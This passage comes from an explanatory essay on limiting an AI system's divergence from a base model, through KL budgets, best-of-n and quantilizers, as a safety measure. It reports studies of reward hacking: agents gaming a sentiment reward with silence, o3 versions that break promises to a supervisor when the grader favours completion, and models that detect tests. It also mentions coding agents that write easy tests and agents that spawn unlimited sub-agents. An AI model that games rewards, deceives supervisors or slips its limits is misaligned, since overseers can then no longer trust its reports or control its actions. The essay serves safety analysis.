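An instruction of 20 bits would therefore need at most 13.9 nats. Δ depends on the length of the description of the event, the reward and the target reward level, plus a small constant. It doesn't depend on how safe the person is or how long the policy keeps maximizing reward afterward.

A policy can also imitate the base model until E happens, which adds no divergence, and then use all the divergence it is allowed. More training data barely helps. It means some simple events are no longer new, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

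No real model performs Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed exactly, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. In a chat of 256 tokens, an RL agent wrote the teacher's lines and the pretrained Mixtral-8x7B model wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of the scores. The agent's network had a built-in limit of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the base policy per chat, because with an ordinary KL penalty the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything.

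The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral, which is worth 0.5, and silence leaves room for many replies. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget on the first few silent turns. After that, the base model gave further silence a higher probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents couldn't make silence certain, but they used almost their whole budget to make it more common.

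GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's transcripts better than the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89%. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agents diverged more from real people than from the base model's imitation of people.

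The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem. The agents behaved simply mainly because this reward happened to favor silence, so their behavior doesn't show that the best way to earn a reward is usually simple. Ten or twenty nats is also more than "a few". Still, if the base model produces a silent chat with probability e⁻²⁰, a policy only 3 nats away could produce one 17% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more cautious base policy. It keeps a set of models of the person that remain plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. If three plausible models put an action at 5%, 2% and 0%, it gets 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes an accurate model of the person, no action gets a higher probability than the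 person would give it. Any policy within a given number of nats of this base policy is then at least as close to the person's policy, and takes no action that the person would never take.

Nobody knows how to compute this policy for a real language model. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important possibility. People must also be available to answer the system's queries, although the probability of a query falls toward zero over time. Staying close to human behavior also limits how far the system can surpass people.

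With an ordinary base model, a reviewer can at least estimate how many nats a specific failure would take. They can write a transcript of the failure, have the base model score the system's tokens in it, and add up the negative log-probabilities. If the total is 12 nats, a 12-nat budget is enough to produce that transcript every time. Producing the failure through any transcript takes fewer nats, because many other transcripts would also show it.

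### Is the budget counted over the whole episode?

Cohen and colleagues also retrained their agents on chats of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20, whereas the longer chats should have looked more normal if divergence per token determined how strange a chat looks. Once an agent has established the silence, it continues through the rest of a longer chat.

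A 10-nat budget over 256 tokens and a 20-nat budget over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the agents with the larger total were silent more often. A reviewer should therefore ask for the total divergence over everything the system does before it resets. Even a per-chat limit is looser than the limit in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which covers the system's whole lifetime. The total also shouldn't restart when a training run replaces its reference model with a newer one.

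For an agent, the episode includes every action it takes and everything that happens in response. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied policies that control insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy put weight on saving money on insulin. One policy stayed close to the base policy at each step, usually giving only slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

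Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies with a penalty on their average divergence per step from the base policy. The best of these scored −73,400 on the true reward, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. When they instead penalized divergence in the situations the two policies encountered and the actions they took over time, the best score was −48,900. With no penalty, it was −599,000.

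The average divergence per step was small but the overall change was large, because divergence adds up over steps, as it does over tokens. The simulated patient responds to a given dose in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its responses add nothing to the total. Limiting the total also limits how far the patient's condition can drift from what it would be under the base policy, but limiting the average does not. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the total to limit is the sequence-level divergence.

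### Is the reward error heavy-tailed?

The proxy reward is the true value of a response plus an error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usefulness of a KL penalty depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose a base policy has heavy-tailed rewards, with probability 1/t³ of exceeding any value t above 1. One response in a billion has a reward above 1,000, and those responses average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 points of average reward with a divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. One response in 10¹⁸ has a reward above a million, and producing those once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed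 with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 points would require a divergence of 112.5 nats.

Kwa and colleagues proved that for every heavy-tailed reward, however small the permitted KL divergence, some policy within that limit has an arbitrarily high average reward. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed but the true value isn't, nearly all of that gain can come from error, with responses no better on average than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

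"Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing useful. But the same proof applies if we replace reward with harm. If accidents under the base policy are rare but can be almost unlimited in size, a policy that diverges from it by only a tiny fraction of a nat can have enormous expected harm. Best-of-n avoids this because it multiplies the expected harm by at most n.

A KL penalty works much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, if the true value has no upper limit, its average rises without limit as the penalty weakens. They found a similar pattern for a filter that keeps only responses above some reward. As the threshold rises, the average true value keeps growing if the error is light-tailed, but returns to the base policy's average if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed. The benefit of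 selection therefore depends on the scorer's errors, while the limit on expected harm does not.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

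Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A simple filter could raise it far more for the same divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a better exploit could exist.

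Light-tailed errors aren't enough to support the claim, because errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of the true value. A reward model might score very good and very bad answers accurately but make large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to overrated mediocre answers, even though the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and true value explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall.

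Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce an error when real outcomes are extreme. For instance, capped rewards give a stock-trading agent no incentive to avoid making a huge loss even larger.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require independence. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. For single responses, they proved that

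gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) is the average density ratio over the new policy's responses, minus 1. Unlike KL divergence, χ² becomes very large when the new policy often gives responses that were extremely rare under the base.

For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy rewards, this guarantee holds only for small n. With a correlation of 0.9, best-of-16 gains at least 0.66 standard deviations of true reward, but by best-of-64, at about 3.2 nats, the formula no longer guarantees any gain. With a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee ends after best-of-5, at 0.8 nats. The true reward may well keep rising beyond these points, but the developer needs evidence other than the correlation and the distance to show that it does.

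### Is the claim about outputs or about dispositions?

A measured KL divergence compares two models' outputs on a particular set of prompts, so two models can match on those prompts and still behave differently on others. This matters less for best-of-n sampling, because the weights stay the same and every candidate answer comes from the base model, on both tested and new prompts. Training changes the weights, so it can change the model's goals in situations nobody measured.

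Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this kind of change in OpenAI's o3. They tested versions of the model from different stages of an RL run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model followed its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, or the people it was supposed to serve. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader and one that follows those people give the same answers, and the KL divergence between them can be zero.

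To separate the two, they made the grader and the developers disagree. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards completing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these roles reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to complete a coding task.

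| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, and in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law, though the increase was smaller and less consistent on some tests. Their choices between users, leadership and the law changed little.

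Højmark and colleagues compared stages of training without measuring KL divergence, so we can't infer from their results how many nats such a change takes or whether a version within a few nats of its base would show it. They also studied only one RL run, and the fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed the model in other ways. But their results do show why good behavior on ordinary tests isn't enough evidence of safety. After fine-tuning on the documents that favored honesty, the late version looked safer than the early one because it broke its promise less often.

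A reviewer should therefore ask for tests in which the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'. Stating the conflict in the prompt may not work. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized such a prompt as a test and chose the answer they expected the testers to prefer. The reviewer should also check whether the base model has been through RL. If the late version of o3 were the base for best-of-n, every candidate answer would already reflect its tendency to follow the grader.

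### What does the restriction cost?

Limiting divergence limits rare good behavior as much as rare bad behavior. If the base model succeeds or fails in a particular way one time in a million, a model within 3 nats of it can do so at most 26% of the time, and best-of-54 sampling at most 0.0054% of the time.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that limiting optimization would probably sacrifice too much capability for the safety it adds, because the limits weaken all of an agent's planning and execution, useful or not. The argument for such limits is that exploiting a flawed reward takes a stronger search than finding the intended behavior, so a quantilizer, or a satisficer (an agent that takes the first option above some threshold), might stop before it reaches the exploit. The paper adds that nobody has tested most methods of this kind in frontier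 systems.

The exception it names is myopic training with approval feedback, which limits what the model can learn from the reward rather than how far the model can move. A coding agent that writes its own tests could learn to write easy ones so that its later code passes. In myopic training, the reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on whether the code later passes. An overseer instead rewards tests that look useful when they are written. The agent then has no incentive to plan an exploit over several steps, though it may also become worse at legitimate long-term planning.

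Google DeepMind's judgment concerns agents in general, and the case for a limit is much stronger when the base model is trusted and already does the task fairly often. If the base model completes a task a quarter of the time and a reliable checker picks out the successes, 16 draws give a 99% chance of success and move the policy at most 1.39 nats. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of appearing in the final answer. Here the limit requires some extra computing and reduces performance very little. With a less reliable checker, more draws can lead to overoptimization, but keeping the number of draws small reduces that risk too.

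This holds only if n stays small. *Embedded Agency* warns that raising a quantilizer's setting seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Moving from best-of-16 to best-of-1,000 might solve a few more problems, but it raises the upper limit on the probability of failure from 16 in a million to 1,000 in a million. A developer who relies on this limit should therefore fix n in advance and repeat the safety calculation before raising n.

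The limit also covers only the system's own choices. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. If a coding agent under a best-of-16 limit writes and launches a second agent, nothing limits the second agent's choices unless the developer applies the same limit to it.
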